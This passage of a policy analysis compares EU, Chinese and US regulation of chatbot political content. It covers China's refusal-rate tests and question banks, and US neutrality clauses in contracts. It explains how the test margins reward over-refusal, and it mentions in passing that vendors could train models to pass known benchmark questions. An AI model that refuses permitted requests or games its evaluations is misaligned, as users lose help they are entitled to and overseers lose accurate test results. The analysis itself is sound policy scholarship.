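So the provider keeps considerable control over the method. It can also ignore the Code, since the European Commission accepts "alternative adequate means" of showing compliance. Soder and Prović expect regulators to look harder at companies that don't use the Code, which will probably lead most providers to use it. They also think the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. The Code is therefore not entirely voluntary, but it gives companies more choice than a filing they must complete before launch.

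The drafters expected the safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at any time. Soder and Prović point out that about 33 models were already above the computing threshold in July 2025, although one provider can have several models. Either way, the chapter covers a small group of very large developers, while China's Measures cover any company with a public chatbot.

The objection is that procedural requirements can still affect content. If a provider identifies disinformation or damage to democratic debate as a systemic risk, it will have to change what the model writes or restrict who can use it and how, because better cybersecurity won't mitigate that risk. An assessment under the law could therefore lead a company to suppress an opinion, even if the law never prescribes one.

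Some people who want a strong AI Act think that politics falls within its scope. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner for technology, objected to using the Code to narrow what legislators had agreed. It warned of deep disruption if providers of the most influential models were to "adopt more extreme political positions", and listed this danger alongside election manipulation, discrimination and illegal content. Treating extreme positions as a hazard requires someone to decide which positions are extreme, which is close to the judgment that American agencies must make about "partisan" outputs.

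Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama see this danger in duties to mitigate negative effects on "society as a whole". Tech Policy Press makes the more measured claim that such duties can unduly restrict expression "if inadequately applied", and cites the Digital Services Act as evidence.

The letter is lobbying, not an official interpretation, and it predates the final Code. Its list of dangers also includes models that "restrict the freedom of information", and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights. A provider that blocked lawful political argument on a large scale could therefore be creating a risk that it has a duty to reduce. China's Article 4 contains no comparable protection for political speech. Europe's duties are procedural in form, but whether they restrict opinions depends on how seriously the Commission takes freedom of expression when it judges a provider's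 choices.

### Points in dispute

The two camps disagree about the following points:

- whether tests, contract terms and codes make broad words predictable, or give officials more ways to impose their own reading
- whether "neutral" describes a property that someone can test, or only the preferences of whoever designs the test
- whether unclear wording is enough to cause overcompliance, or companies need to fear losing the whole market
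- whether companies can keep government and public models separate
- whether a duty to manage risk leaves political content alone in practice
- whether Western models avoid political subjects as Chinese models do, and whether the law is the reason
- whether a developer can challenge the state's reading in time

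## How China turned its values rule into tests

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires chatbots to uphold the core socialist values but gives engineers no way to measure whether they do. In February 2024, about six months after the Measures took effect, a Chinese standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), set percentages for measuring this. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, sets out how a provider should test a service before filing. The provider can run the tests itself or hire an agency. At least three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign a self-run assessment.

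Many of the companies that must pass these tests helped write them. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, SenseTime and Zhipu AI are among the drafters, alongside universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This supports Chen and Xu's point that Chinese AI governance involves more than orders from the top.

### Eight kinds of forbidden content

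TC260-003 sorts what can go wrong into 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Article 4's seven examples of banned content, almost word for word (subversion, separatism, harm to the state's image and so on), plus anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, and other types |
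| Commercial violations | 5 | Including infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Including defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to health |
| Failure to meet the needs of special services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine |

The first group has the core socialist values in its title, but none of the twelve values is among the eight subjects it lists. A chatbot can therefore pass without ever mentioning patriotism or friendship, as long as it avoids separatism and the other seven subjects. TC260-003 requires providers to check what users type to guide the model towards "positive" content, but it sets no score for how positive the output is.

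The test is therefore narrower than the rule. Ge Chen's description of AI as serving state ideology fits Article 4 better than this list of prohibitions, although several of the prohibitions protect the state from criticism.

### Screening the training data

The screening starts before the model exists. Chinese industry analysts call the approach "safe in, safe out", on the theory that a model can't repeat what it never learned. TC260-003 requires the following steps:

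1. Before collecting text, images or other data from a source, the provider assesses the source. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not collect from it.
2. After collection, the provider checks the data again and may not train on any source above the same 5% limit.
3. The provider filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models (programs that sort content into categories) and human inspection.
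4. People then examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks. Software examines a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

The phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" comes from the 2019 rules on online content, which list 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types. For training data, it mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups. If 6,000 of a foreign newspaper's 100,000 articles fall under any of those risks, the 5% limit requires the provider to leave out the whole newspaper, including the 94,000 harmless articles. TC260-003 also prohibits training on information that the authorities have blocked, and it requires a "reasonable" balance between foreign and domestic sources without giving a ratio.

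People who label data for the model's further training work under similar controls. The provider must write labelling rules for all 31 risks, and a second person must approve every safety label. Two companion standards, one on labelling and one on training data, go into more detail. A draft of the labelling standard would have required at least 30% of all labels to be safety labels. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in its introduction to a draft of the training data standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that "safety" there includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

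These are probably the easiest requirements to evade. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thinks companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers also told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data sources are hard to enforce. A chatbot's answers are easier to check because an official can just type in a question.

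### Keywords and question banks

TC260-003 calls for providers to build a keyword library and three question banks, or sets of test prompts. One bank tests whether the model's answers are acceptable, another contains questions the model must refuse, and the last contains questions it must not refuse.

| Tool | Minimum size | Minimum for each risk or subject | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
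| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each values risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | None | None |
| Bank for testing answers | 2,000 questions | 50 for each values or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each values or discrimination risk | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
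| Questions not to refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 300 | Model refuses no more than 5% |

The provider has to run the 90% test three times, each time with at least 1,000 questions. People check the answers in one round, keyword software in another and a classification model in the third. The provider should update the keyword library at least once a week, and the question banks for testing answers and refusals at least once a month.

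Most of the minimum sizes are recommendations, worded with "should" instead of "shall", and failing one does not change the overall result. The pass marks and the total of 500 questions to refuse are "shall" requirements. Failing one of these doesn't necessarily end the process, because a provider can report that it meets the requirements "partially" and explain either its plan to fix the problem or an alternative measure that works equally well.

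Political content gets more attention than the other risks. The keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse only need to cover the values and discrimination groups, so a provider can leave trade secrets and defamation out of both. These requirements support Bit Wise's conclusion that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line".

The 90% mark is lenient by comparison. A model can give forbidden answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, although Article 4 allows no mistakes. The mark also applies to all 31 risks combined. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a provider may include only 50 about harm to national security or the state's image, and a model that gets all 50 wrong loses 2.5 percentage points.

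The tests don't require anyone to try to trick the model. Each consists of a question and an answer, so a chatbot could pass and still answer a forbidden question when a user rephrases it as academic research. Providers also have to monitor what users type once the service is running. TC260-003 requires measures such as suspending users who enter illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day.

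### Why a model needs a margin to pass

Suppose a model would give acceptable answers to exactly 90% of all possible questions. A sample of 1,000 will contain 900 acceptable answers on average, but the count typically varies by chance by about 9 or 10 in either direction (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5). The model therefore passes only about half the time, even though it meets the standard. The refusal test works the same way, but with a smaller sample and a higher pass mark.

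| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing (90% mark, 1,000 questions) | True rate of refusing forbidden questions | Chance of passing (95% mark, 300 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | 94% | 28% |
| 90% | 53% | 95% | 57% |
| 91% | 88% | 96% | 85% |
| 92% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

To pass 99 times in 100, a model needs a true rate of about 92% on the answer test and slightly more than 97% on the refusal test. If the three rounds of the answer test use independent samples and the same definition of an acceptable answer, a model with a true rate of exactly 90% passes all three about 15% of the time.

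These figures assume that each question is drawn independently from a very large supply. If the provider draws 1,000 questions from a bank of only 2,000, and the model always answers a given question the same way, chance affects the result less and a true rate of about 91.4% is enough. A company testing itself could also draw another sample after a bad result, since TC260-003 sets no limit on retests. The margin matters more when an official runs the test with unfamiliar questions.

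Refusing more questions is often the easiest way to gain two percentage points. A refusal contains no subversion, discrimination or false information, so it normally counts as an acceptable answer. The exception is special services such as medical advice, where unhelpful content is itself one of the 31 risks. A chatbot that refused everything would score close to 100% on the answer test and exactly 100% on the questions it is supposed to refuse. Sampling alone therefore gives companies a reason for some caution, even when they know precisely what the state forbids.

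Chinese companies aim to exceed the official requirements, though not necessarily because of sampling. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. It says provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires.

### Questions a model must not refuse

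The 5% cap on refusing permitted questions stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. These questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Because chance affects this result too, a model's true refusal rate on permitted questions has to be below about 2.8% to pass 99 times in 100. A provider must therefore teach its model to refuse more than 97% of the questions it should refuse and fewer than 3% of the permitted ones, although both sets include questions about Chinese politics.

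Crude keyword filters make the test hard to pass. If a bank of 500 permitted questions includes the minimum of 20 each on the political system and heroic martyrs, a filter that blocks both subjects refuses 40 questions, or 8% of the bank, and will almost certainly fail. The provider has to separate dangerous questions about the political system from harmless ones, which is more work than blocking the subject.

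The cap still leaves room to avoid sensitive subjects. It applies to the bank as a whole, so a model that refuses every question about heroic martyrs and nothing else has a refusal rate of only 4% and would pass about 95 times in 100. The provider also writes the questions, so it could ask when the People's Republic was founded but not about the famine a decade later. The provider of a specialised model, such as a chatbot for tax advice, may leave unrelated subjects out of the permitted bank and should then include them among the questions to refuse, so declining to discuss Chinese history counts as correct behaviour for such a model.

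A model also has to answer permitted questions without producing forbidden content, so the safest answer to a question about the political system is the official one. The cap discourages providers from overcomplying by refusing to answer, but they can still overcomply by repeating the government's position whenever a subject seems risky.

### The 2025 national standard

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gave the tests a higher status when it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies have no general legal duty to follow. But Bit Wise expected the draft to become binding in practice, because providers have to submit documents based on it when they file.

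Later versions kept almost all the numbers from TC260-003 but moved most of them. The May 2024 draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), gave the pass marks for answers and refusals and the sizes of the banks only in an appendix "for reference". The final version put the 90% mark back into the main text, which also contains the 5% limit on bad data sources. The list of 31 risks has also moved to a reference appendix, although the 90% mark still depends on it.

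The appendix is more detailed than TC260-003. For each requirement, it describes how to test, the expected result and when to judge the service "compliant". The answer test now has two rounds, one by people and one by software. Question banks must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, including images, audio and video. Providers can therefore no longer test a multilingual chatbot only in Chinese, which could miss answers on forbidden subjects in other languages.

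The national standard drops several requirements that were in TC260-003. One required a company that built its service on somebody else's foundation model (a general model that other companies adapt) to use one already filed with the regulator. Some lawyers had interpreted this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while others thought a company could use them after enough further training. The standard also drops the ban on training with blocked information, the call for "positive" content and a passage on long-term dangers such as AI that deceives people or replicates itself. Providers may now decide how many forbidden inputs lead to a suspension.

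New sections require providers to look for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that make a model misbehave when someone triggers them. The new sections also cover models that run on phones and other devices. Each of these models must have its own keyword library and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. The provider must update the library regularly when the device goes online. In an introduction to the text from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

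### Filing and official testing

A company that scores well on its own tests still has to complete a filing process before putting a chatbot online. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed this process from official documents and interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in the spring of 2024. Companies usually began with an algorithm registration, which comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. Providers of public generative AI services then had to complete a much harder filing.

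For this filing, a provider submits its safety assessment, user agreement, labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also creates accounts so the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration can test the model before release. If officials dislike the answers, the provider trains the model further and the officials test it again, which can take several rounds. Some of the lawyers said that the Administration had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies.

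Passing the published tests is necessary but not sufficient, because the Administration also runs tests of its own. It publishes neither the questions nor the pass mark for its own tests, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other sensitive content to be central.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese technology regulation, reported that many companies did not need a licence and only had to register their safety assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, because officials can keep such a service offline. But the lawyers contradicted each other on several points and described procedures that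 kept changing. In August 2024, the head of the Administration also promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost.

A company can't formally fail, but it must keep adjusting its model until officials accept it, and a company still doing so doesn't appear in the public record. In May 2024, the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The regulator hadn't necessarily rejected the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to release them.

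The Administration has since accepted far more services. The total was 190 by August 2024 and, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 by the end of 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) puts it at 1,112 by 31 August 2026. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026.

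By that date, another 955 applications had registered with a local office instead of filing, a lighter process for products that use an already filed model through a programming interface or similar connection. One filed model can therefore support many products, which saves the regulator work but also spreads any tendencies in that model's output. The provider must show users the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number.

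The growth shows that officials are not using the process to keep the market small. We can't tell from it how much companies had to change their models to enter the market, because the regulator doesn't publish the number of rounds or the changes it asked for.

Officials also act after launch. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products by July 2026 and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information. The products outnumber filed and registered services several times over, so most of them were probably not on either list.

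### Chatbots that act like people

According to the same bulletin, separate interim measures for human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking or manner of speaking. They also address the relationship between user and chatbot, which TC260-003 hardly covers.

The regulator accepted comments on a draft until 25 January 2026. According to *China*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, the draft required training data to conform to socialist values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture". It repeated familiar bans on endangering national security, honour or unity, and added bans on emotional manipulation and on designs meant to make users dependent or isolate them from other people. A chatbot would have to remind heavily dependent users that it isn't human and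 suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user proposed suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation.

A test made up of separate questions and answers can't easily detect these problems. Each message from an AI companion may be harmless while months of them discourage a lonely user from seeing friends. The draft's safeguards therefore depend more on monitoring users over time, which requires the provider to learn more about them. Providers have begun filing such services, and the 133 services that the Cyberspace Administration accepted in September and October 2026 included one.

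### What the numbers leave open

TC260-003 gives Chinese providers much more detail about procedure than Article 4 does, but not much more about what the rule means. It specifies how many questions to ask about harm to the state's image but does not define such harm. It requires each provider to write its own "basis for judgment" for each of the 31 risks. Two careful companies could therefore judge the same answer differently and both report a score above 90%. If an official disagreed with them, neither side could cite a published definition.

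"Refusal" has no definition either, so one tester may count a deflection as a refusal and another may not. The difference affects both the 95% mark and the 5% cap, and a provider could be tempted to count deflections as refusals in one bank but as answers in the other. The instruction to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer all others also lets the company decide the hard cases.

Providers must repeat their assessment after "important" updates, but neither document explains which updates are important, so companies that change their models every few weeks may not know when to reassess. Providers must also update the keyword library in line with "actual cybersecurity requirements", and their monitoring staff must keep up with national policy. A question that was harmless when a provider passed its test may therefore, a month later, belong in the bank of questions to refuse, and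 the provider must notice the change itself.

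## How the United States turned neutrality into contract terms

American agencies apply the two Unbiased AI Principles of Executive Order 14319 by requesting documents from vendors and putting clauses in their contracts. Officials have no set threshold for neutrality and decide case by case whether a model complies. The first step after the order was OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to agencies known as M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline.

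### Documents instead of test scores

M-26-04 applies to every LLM an agency buys, whatever its purpose, including models inside other software. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. For models under a free open-source licence, agencies only need a procedure for checking them before use.

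Every request for bids must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates permitted from forbidden uses
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

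Most of this is ordinary product documentation, so a vendor can meet the minimum without changing its model. An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for "enhanced" disclosures. These include the system prompt, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, the methods and results of its bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to another company's model. The agency can also ask about training done abroad and changes made to comply with other governments' rules. Where practicable, agencies should not demand model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which developers guard closely.

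Chinese providers must also tell officials what their chatbots block, and a short keyword list counts against them. An American official reading a similar disclosure is more likely to object that the vendor blocks too much or blocks only one side's arguments.

M-26-04 doesn't define "partisan", set a passing score for bias tests or tell agencies what to do with the scores they receive. OMB notes that the principles matter more for some products than for others. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality. The order called for this flexibility when it warned against over-prescription, but the flexibility also means that two agencies could read the same documents about the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

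### Material terms and an expiry date

Agencies must include terms on the Unbiased AI Principles in every new LLM order or request for bids. Where practicable, they should also add these terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

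OMB also tells agencies to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", meaning they are important enough that breaking them can affect payment or justify termination. On its face, the memo applies this label to the disclosures, so the clearest breach would be refusing to hand over documents. The label's stated purpose is to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct an identified problem, so a vendor that fixes its chatbot after a slanted answer should be safe.

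The False Claims Act penalises contractors that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. If neutrality is a material term, a company that bills an agency for a model it knows to be partisan could also face a claim under that law, as well as lose the contract. Vague wording should make it harder to prove that the company knew, but few companies would want to rely on that defence in court.

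M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order would remain in effect, and presumably so would the terms in contracts already signed.

### GSA's draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a clause it adopts can spread through much of the government. It first circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In March it followed with an informal draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), which was far stricter than OMB's memo.

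GSA's March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles. It would also have banned them from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, but it left out the exceptions in the order's second principle for judgments that users ask for or can readily see. Read literally, the draft would have stopped contractors from building in a point of view and disclosing it, an option that Lawfare considered a low bar.

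The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. These could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The vendor had to supply tools to automate the tests but had no right to see the questions or the method. The government could share the results but didn't have to. Like China's internet regulator, GSA would have kept its questions secret, but it wanted to test the product in use rather than before launch.

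The March draft also barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If a vendor's policy forbade building profiles of political activists and a federal agency asked for one, the vendor could not have relied on that policy, because the clause overrode the company's commercial terms and licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights, so the ban seems to have concerned filters and company rules more than the model's learned behavior. The Chinese standard, by contrast, requires refusals.

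As the order directed, the draft made the vendor liable for reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency ended a contract because the vendor had not complied with the principles. GSA also wanted vendors to follow, on request and as far as possible, any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract, so a vendor's duties could have changed after it signed. The two sides could have renegotiated the paragraphs on intellectual property or data formats for a particular order under the contract, but not the one on neutrality.

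### What survived in June

GSA postponed the clause after contractors objected strongly, and published a revised version in the Federal Register on 17 June 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), both law-firm client alerts, compare the two drafts.

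| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When an LLM processes government data, unless it is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase |
| Duty to follow the principles | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Ensure compliance |
| DEI | Named as an example of a dogma | Not named |
| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Banned | No ban |
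| Government benchmarks | No duty to disclose them | Disclosed only if the government cites bias as grounds for action against the vendor |
| Termination for bias | No guaranteed notice or chance to correct the fault; no cap on decommissioning costs | Written notice and a chance to correct the fault; costs capped at a percentage of contract value |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must "maximize" use of American LLMs; some foreign components allowed |

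The new title refers to safeguarding data. Most of the changes helped vendors, but Jenner & Block call the duty of neutrality the one area where the June draft is stricter, because a contractor that must "ensure" compliance can no longer excuse a slanted answer by showing that it made a normal commercial effort. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so no vendor can honestly promise that every answer will be neutral. The June draft also lists ways ideology might enter a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference documents that a chatbot searches before it answers.

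Without the ban on refusals, vendors could again apply their own use policies to government customers. Refusals might still count against them under the neutrality terms if the model declined requests from only one political side. Jenner & Block advises contractors to check how their systems handle politically sensitive questions and to record relevant requests that the models decline.

GSA has a reasonable argument for keeping its benchmarks secret. A vendor that knew the questions could train its model to answer them without changing the rest of its behaviour. Chinese providers write their own question banks, which makes this kind of evasion easy. But secrecy also hides flaws in the tests. Under the June draft, a vendor could examine a benchmark only after the government had used it as grounds for action, so it could dispute the result but not design its model with the test in mind. Publishing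 the method and a few sample questions would reduce this problem without revealing the whole test.

The June text was still a draft when comments closed on 3 August 2026. The accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), requested comments before GSA took "future action". It named two possibilities, formal rulemaking and a deviation, which would let GSA use the clause without first amending its regulation. GSA held a public listening session on 14 July, where officials asked for specific and practical suggestions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

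### What vendors and civil society groups objected to

The most detailed criticism came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Salesforce. It supports the administration's aim of bringing more AI into government but considers the neutrality terms impossible to carry out as written. It argues that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to translate into technical measures that stop users from eliciting slanted answers. BSA says that relaxing the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts" would help, but that contractors still won't know how to configure their products if they don't know how to interpret the principles.

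BSA also sees a contradiction in the clause. Contractors must keep improving how they detect and reduce bias, yet the neutrality principle suggests that they may not filter outputs. The objection is probably overstated, because a filter that removes unprompted campaigning for either party doesn't obviously encode a partisan judgment. But the vendor must still decide what counts as campaigning, and an official may disagree.

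Many contractors don't control the model they use. For example, a consultancy might build an agency's benefits chatbot on an OpenAI model. The June draft divides responsibility among developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and gives each group its own terms, which the main contractor has to pass on. BSA replies that contractors generally have no leverage over developers, and that the publishers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) will never agree to special terms for the government. The consultancy can't retrain the model, so it would have to correct any slant with a system prompt or a filter, but the clause lists system prompts among the ways ideology can get in.

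In a letter to GSA on 11 June, three Republican senators raised a related concern that the clause made main contractors liable for AI subcontractors that might have no direct contract with the government. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but called the terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026).

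The Business Software Alliance wants GSA to replace its own benchmarks with widely accepted public ones. If government tests remain, it wants advance notice and a limit on how often they occur. It also wants to remove liability for decommissioning costs, since a vendor can't price the risk of failing a test it hasn't seen. The cap in the June draft partly resolves this objection. If a contracting officer set it at 10% of a $2 million contract, the vendor would know it could owe no more than $200,000 for decommissioning.

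These groups represent companies that would prefer lighter duties, so their predictions that vendors will leave the federal market deserve some scepticism. But a coalition led by EPIC, a privacy organisation that usually wants more regulation of technology companies, also objected to the neutrality terms. It asked GSA to keep the draft's privacy and security protections and delete the Unbiased AI Principles. It warned that undefined requirements give the government wide discretion, and that an administration could use this to press developers to change their models to suit its political aims. Trade groups and privacy advocates disagree about much of the clause, so their agreement on this point deserves some weight.

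### Changes made for other governments

OMB's list of enhanced disclosures includes any change to a model made to comply with "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which covers American states as well as foreign countries. Agencies can choose whether to request this disclosure. GSA's March draft required it within 30 days of the award and extended it to commercial compliance frameworks. The June draft kept the requirement but applied it to the laws, regulations and policies of other governments.

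An agency could have good reasons to want this information. A model adapted to satisfy China's Article 4 might avoid certain subjects or repeat official positions, and an American buyer should know that. But the same question also covers the EU. If a developer identifies disinformation as a systemic risk under the AI Act and trains its model to write less of it, the developer may have to report the change to an American agency. Neither OMB nor GSA forbids such changes, but an official who already sees European rules as censorship might treat the disclosure as a sign of ideological encoding.

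The Business Software Alliance (BSA) points out that companies often can't say which law caused a feature. A firm that sells worldwide may add human oversight controls because customers want them and both American and European law require them. BSA would limit disclosure to systems that were materially changed from the standard product at a foreign government's request. That rule would probably reveal a model customised for Chinese censors, but it would miss European safety measures that the developer applied to every customer. BSA also warns of a chilling effect on companies that invest early in responsible practices, but it gives no example.

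### The Energy Department's clause

Individual agencies could act without waiting for GSA. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, took effect immediately and provided a ready-made contract clause. It applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, but not to management and operating contracts, such as those for the national laboratories, because the department needs more time to decide how the rules should apply to research. Word processors and spreadsheets with minor AI features may also be exempt.

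Under the clause's own definition of neutrality, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". The executive order left open whether an unintended slant breaks the rule. Under this definition it does, because the test is how the system behaves, whatever the developer intended. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the clause has no exception for a slant that the vendor has disclosed.

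"Any viewpoint" is also very broad. A chatbot that explains why radiation from a badly shielded source is dangerous disadvantages the viewpoint that the radiation is harmless. The clause requires truth-seeking too, which suggests that the factual answer should take priority, but it doesn't rank truth-seeking against neutrality or limit neutrality to contested subjects.

Vendors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias and update the tests periodically. Where feasible, the tests should include paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political sides. It isn't clear who writes the tests, because the clause calls them "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", but the contractor will see them. Vendors must also verify compliance every year and report the results on request.

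Surprisingly, a clause that implements an order against "woke AI" includes demographic bias. The Department of Energy explains that bias matters because the government must serve all citizens "equitably", and its officials must consider civil rights before they buy an AI system. A vendor that works to remove racial stereotypes from its model could therefore cite the department's clause in its defence, despite what section 1 of the executive order says about DEI.

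The clause goes further than OMB's memo by making compliance with the principles themselves material, along with the disclosures. Payment can therefore depend on how the model behaves, even if the vendor has handed over every document.

### The Pentagon's templates

John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, later issued guidance for its buyers in a memo dated 20 October 2026. The memo included three templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), an article on the news site DefenseScoop. The office that needs the AI uses the first template to select the disclosures that suit the purchase. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides contract language for the statement of work.

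Tenaglia said that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let the armed services and defence agencies adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. A developer that sells to both the Army and the Navy might therefore sign two differently worded versions of the same duty. The Pentagon also repeated OMB's point that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer. Because M-26-04 exempts national security systems, the templates are mandatory for only part of what the military buys.

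### The reference to DEI

The order prohibits manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", but only some of the documents that implement it include the words "such as DEI".

| Document | Date | Example of a dogma |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | DEI |
| M-26-04, from OMB | December 2025 | None |
| Draft clause, from GSA | March 2026 | "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" |
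| Contract clause, from the Department of Energy | May 2026 | None |
| Revised draft clause, as Crowell & Moring describe it | June 2026 | None |

OMB did not explain why it left out DEI. The omission makes the text more even-handed and easier to defend as a neutral product specification, but also vaguer, because DEI was the only example of what "dogma" meant. A vendor cannot tell from the June draft alone whether a chatbot's explanation of unconscious bias would count as dogma, though it can get a good idea of what officials dislike by also reading the executive order.

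The deletion might still matter in a dispute. A contracting officer seeking to end a contract over a reply that favoured DEI could no longer cite the deleted words and would have to show that the reply was "ideological dogma". The officer would also have to apply that phrase to a nationalist or libertarian slant. But the order remains in force and the same administration interprets both texts, so the change is small unless someone outside the administration reviews the decision.

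### From a disputed answer to termination

Suppose the Energy Department buys a chatbot that answers the public's questions about heating. Someone asks whether their state should subsidise heat pumps, and the chatbot gives four arguments for subsidies and one against. An employee of the department thinks this is partisan. Under the department's clause, the complaint could proceed as follows:

1. The employee reports the answer to the department or to the vendor. The vendor must have a process for sorting and dealing with reports, and must give the department a summary on request.
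2. Officials decide whether the answer is part of a pattern, because the clause concerns systematic bias. They can ask for the vendor's test results, including any paired-prompt tests.
3. If they find "material instances of systematic bias", the vendor must promptly propose and make corrections at its own expense. It might change the system prompt, for example.
4. If officials reasonably determine that the vendor has materially failed to comply, they may send a written notice with a deadline. The vendor must then produce an acceptable plan and carry it out.
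5. If the problem remains after the deadline, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or end the contract.

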